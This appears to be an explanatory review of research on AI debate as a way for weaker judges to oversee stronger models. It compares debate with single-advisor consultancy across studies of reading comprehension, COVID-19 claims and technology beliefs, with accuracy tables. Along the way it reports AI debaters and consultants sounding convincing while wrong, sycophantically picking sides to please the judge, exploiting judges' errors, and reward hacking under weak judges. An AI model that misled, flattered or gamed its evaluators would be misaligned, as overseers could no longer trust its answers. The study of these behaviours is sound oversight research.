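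The debaters also narrow the dispute, so the judge can settle a large question by checking a small part of it. Suppose one AI claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are really 78,498. Its opponent asks how many are below 500,000 and how many are above. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, so the opponent picks a half with a wrong count and asks the AI to split it again. After about 20 rounds, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. Mathematicians believe this class is much larger than NP, the problems such a judge could settle by checking one AI's solution.

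Human disputes seldom divide this neatly, so the proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say only experiments can confirm. They intended debate mainly as a training method. If true arguments usually win, an AI trained by debating a copy of itself should learn to give true answers, and its users would not need to watch debates.

### A single advisor as the comparison

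Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question it. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy to represent the worst case of training on human approval, where an AI learns to sound right whether or not it is. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in a similar position to the judge in consultancy.

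Most chatbots, however, choose their own answers and are right more than half the time, whereas a consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that this probably makes consultancy easy to beat. A stricter test is whether judges do better with debate than alone.

### Experiments that hid the evidence from the judge

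The first tests found no benefit. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave people an argument for each of two answers to a question about a long text. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments. Its judges, who had up to five minutes with the text, were right 72.2% of the time with the arguments and 74.8% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

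Debate did better when researchers hid the text from the judges and let the debaters quote from it, with software confirming that the quotations were genuine. Michael and colleagues did this with human debaters, and Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did it with AI debaters:

| | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
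| Human debaters and judges (Michael and colleagues) | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| AI debaters, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI debaters and judges (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 argued. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. The second result is an important argument for debate, since unopposed chatbots have been about as effective at promoting false beliefs as at correcting them.

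Hiding the text matters because the debaters' quotations then give judges facts they could not get any other way, so debate may help even if it does little to expose bad arguments. Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on nine tasks and found that debate beat consultancy on all of them. But debate clearly beat the judge's unaided answers only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. In the study by Khan and colleagues, AI judges who could read the text were right 92.5% of the time, far more often than those who only saw a debate about it.

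Second, the texts were science fiction stories, so the judges had no existing beliefs about them. In 91% of the sessions run by Michael and colleagues, judges initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Such experiments cannot show whether debate works on someone who has already made up their mind.

Most of these models also had no training in debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model was trained on mathematics problems using a weaker AI judge's verdicts. It reached higher accuracy, and kept it for longer, when it faced a critic than when the judge assessed its answers without one.

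### Mainstream and sceptical judges of COVID-19 claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether claims were true, such as that home-made cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or a single copy arguing for an assigned side, and judged the claim again. The AIs could cite scientific sources. The table shows accuracy before and after the questioning, across 448 sessions of each kind.

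| | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 64.2% → 71.1% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| Consultancy | 63.4% → 55.9% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate helped mainstream judges most, because their final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points, which could be chance. But debate itself improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. The groups differed in how they responded to a consultant. When a wrong consultant contradicted a right answer, mainstream judges gave up the answer in about 60% of cases and sceptics in 39%. Sceptics accepted a right consultant's correction in 72% of cases, almost as often as mainstream judges did (78%), so stubbornness alone doesn't explain the difference.

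Consultancy also left people overconfident. Their Brier score was 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. After debate, it was 0.231.

### Judges with mistaken ideas about technology

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study with 507 people and less familiar topics. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for instance that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. About half chose the false statement.

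Participants then chose between two specific claims. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, restricting an existing market. The other was that it funded research into such flights and then decided they weren't viable. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, they chose again. One group answered a different question on the same subject after the debate, to test whether the correction carried over.

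| | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The first and third rows appear to show a large advantage for debate, with a gain of 16.3 points against a loss of 2.5. But more than half of that 18.8-point gap comes from the groups' starting points. The debate group began 10 points lower, below the 50% expected from guessing, and finished only 9 points higher. In the debate group, 51% held the right general belief, compared with 60% in the consultancy group. With so few people, chance could easily explain both the difference in final accuracy and the difference between the debate group's 57.6% and guessing. People who started with the wrong general belief improved most, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but were still wrong more than half the time.

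The evidence that corrections carry over to related questions is weaker still. Carro and colleagues infer it from the similar final accuracies in the first two rows, but the uncertainty in that comparison runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the two could differ a lot. When they tested the 58.4% against guessing and adjusted for the number of tests, the p-value was 1.0, so the result gave no reason to think people did better than guessing.

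There is better evidence that debate helps on the question debated. Another 232 people read such debates and answered again before joining group discussions. Across these people and the first group, 324 in all, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Fifty-eight people switched from a wrong answer to a right one and 25 did the reverse, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Debate therefore seems to help, but by closer to 10 percentage points than 16.

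### Keeping right answers

In both studies, the figures reveal how often people changed their minds when they were right and when they were wrong:

| | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 15% | 45% |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 31% | 46% |
| Technology claims, debate (324 people) | 16% | 35% |
| Technology claims, consultancy | 44% | 41% |

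People corrected their mistakes about as often with a single advisor as with two opposing ones, but they gave up far fewer right answers when two advisors debated. This is an improvement in appropriate reliance. It also means that debate is mainly useful as protection against bad advice, since neither study shows that debate makes people more willing to accept a correction.

The value of such protection depends on how often the advisor is wrong. In the COVID-19 study, people reached the right answer about 84% of the time after consulting an AI that argued for it, and 37% of the time after consulting one that argued for the wrong answer. If those rates held, a single advisor that was right about 70% of the time would match debate's 70.1% accuracy. Many chatbots would exceed that on ordinary factual questions. Debate is therefore most useful for questions that an AI often gets wrong, or when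 it might be trying to mislead.

### Juries of people and of AIs

An organisation could also have several people judge the same debate. Carro and colleagues simulated this by sorting participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counting each group's votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes counted in proportion to each person's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%.

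Weighted voting gave the highest final accuracy of any method in the study, but it was right in only two more groups than ordinary voting, and both improved by 19.4 points. Individuals in these groups improved by only 13 points, so voting magnified their gains. If three people are each right 58.6% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right 62.8% of the time, close to the observed 62.5%. By the same arithmetic, voting makes a group less accurate than its individual members when they are usually wrong. In groups where most people held the wrong general belief, even weighted voting was right only 44.4% of the time after the debate.

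Judges' confidence gave some indication of their accuracy. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 75% of the time, although they made up only about a quarter of the judges.

Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. When groups of two to four people talked for up to ten minutes after the debate, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. About as many people abandoned a right answer as corrected a wrong one. In another version, each person discussed the question with two AIs arguing for different answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance, and confidence again rose by 5 points.

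Panels of AI judges showed more clearly that discussion can lead judges away from the right answer. Carro and colleagues instructed some judges to hold the right general belief and others the wrong one. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up in 25.8% of cases, while a lone judge with the wrong answer adopted the right one in 17.7%. Lone judges who were right switched more often despite having reported greater confidence, but the difference in switching was uncertain after adjustment for confidence.

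Requiring the panel to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models. In mixed panels of seven, 11.1% of correct minority judges switched to the wrong answer, while 27.8% of mistaken ones switched to the right answer, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in mixed panels also had different invented personal backgrounds, so the improvement may not have come from the mix of models. An organisation that uses several AI judges should therefore avoid using copies of one model, and should count the judges' votes before they see one another's opinions.

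### Why AI judges gained less

Carro and colleagues also had eight AI models judge the debates alone. Without instructions about what to believe, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after debate, which could be due to chance. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, and that of three other commercial models barely changed. All three small open models got worse, with Gemma 3 4B falling from 72.3% to 47.5%.

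The commercial models' high starting accuracy may explain much of this. People in these experiments gave up 16% of their right answers and corrected 35% of their wrong ones. A judge that switched at those rates would become more accurate only if it started below about 69%, because above that it would lose more right answers than it gained. Starting from 85%, it would fall to 77%. Claude Sonnet 4 switched more often when it was wrong (18% of cases) than when it was right (10%), but it had 162 right answers to lose and only 28 wrong ones to correct.

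By contrast, the AI judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment could not see the story being debated, so they started near 50% accuracy and gained a great deal. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information and less when it must overturn a belief.

To create AI judges with mistaken beliefs, the researchers told models to answer from an assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Among judges assigned the wrong belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. A model that kept the wrong answer may have just been playing the assigned role, so these results are a poor guide to how an AI would respond to evidence against something it learned in training.

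The judge's capability and training may also matter. Small models may be too weak to follow the arguments. A judge almost as capable as the debaters has less to learn from them, as Elasky and colleagues found with critics. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging debates is unfamiliar to models trained mostly to answer questions directly.

An AI can be a good judge even if debate improves its accuracy only slightly. The five commercial models were right 79% to 96% of the time after debate, far more often than people. In the COVID-19 study, copies of GPT-4o with personas modelled on the human participants were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for the participants. The title of Carro and colleagues' paper is therefore too sweeping. But their results show that a developer can't assume debate will improve an AI judge and should compare the judge's accuracy with and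 without it.

### What can tilt a debate

A debate can favour the wrong side for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions before a weaker AI judge. When the debaters took turns, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker in five of the six model pairings. The second speaker can answer the first in every round and has the last word. The 2026 study avoided this by having both debaters write their arguments for each round at the same time, and by swapping the order in which judges read them.

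The same experiment tested whether models argue better for what they believe. The researchers asked each model for its opinion several times, in different words, and kept only questions it answered consistently. Debaters won more often when they defended their own opinion. But on any given question, the judge chose the same side in about 85% of debates, whichever models were arguing. If the judge shared the debaters' opinions, they would have won more often when defending those opinions, however well they argued. Another AI compared single arguments from the same model and rated those against the model's own opinion as clearer and more relevant. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that sincere arguments are more convincing.

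Models that could choose a side also tended to pick the one that suited their description of the judge, even when it contradicted their own opinion. This is a form of sycophancy, and designers can prevent it by assigning the sides. Judges should then give weight only to the debaters' arguments, as with Israel's devil's advocates. A debater trained to win may also learn to exploit a judge's systematic errors, which can skew the debate.

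The 2018 proposal assumes that lies are hard to defend, but a debater that believes a false answer is not lying and may defend it as well as its opponent defends the truth. In the experiments with human judges, the researchers always gave one side the right answer. Outside an experiment, two copies of a model may make the same mistake, and the judge would then hear the right answer only if someone thought to assign it to one of them.
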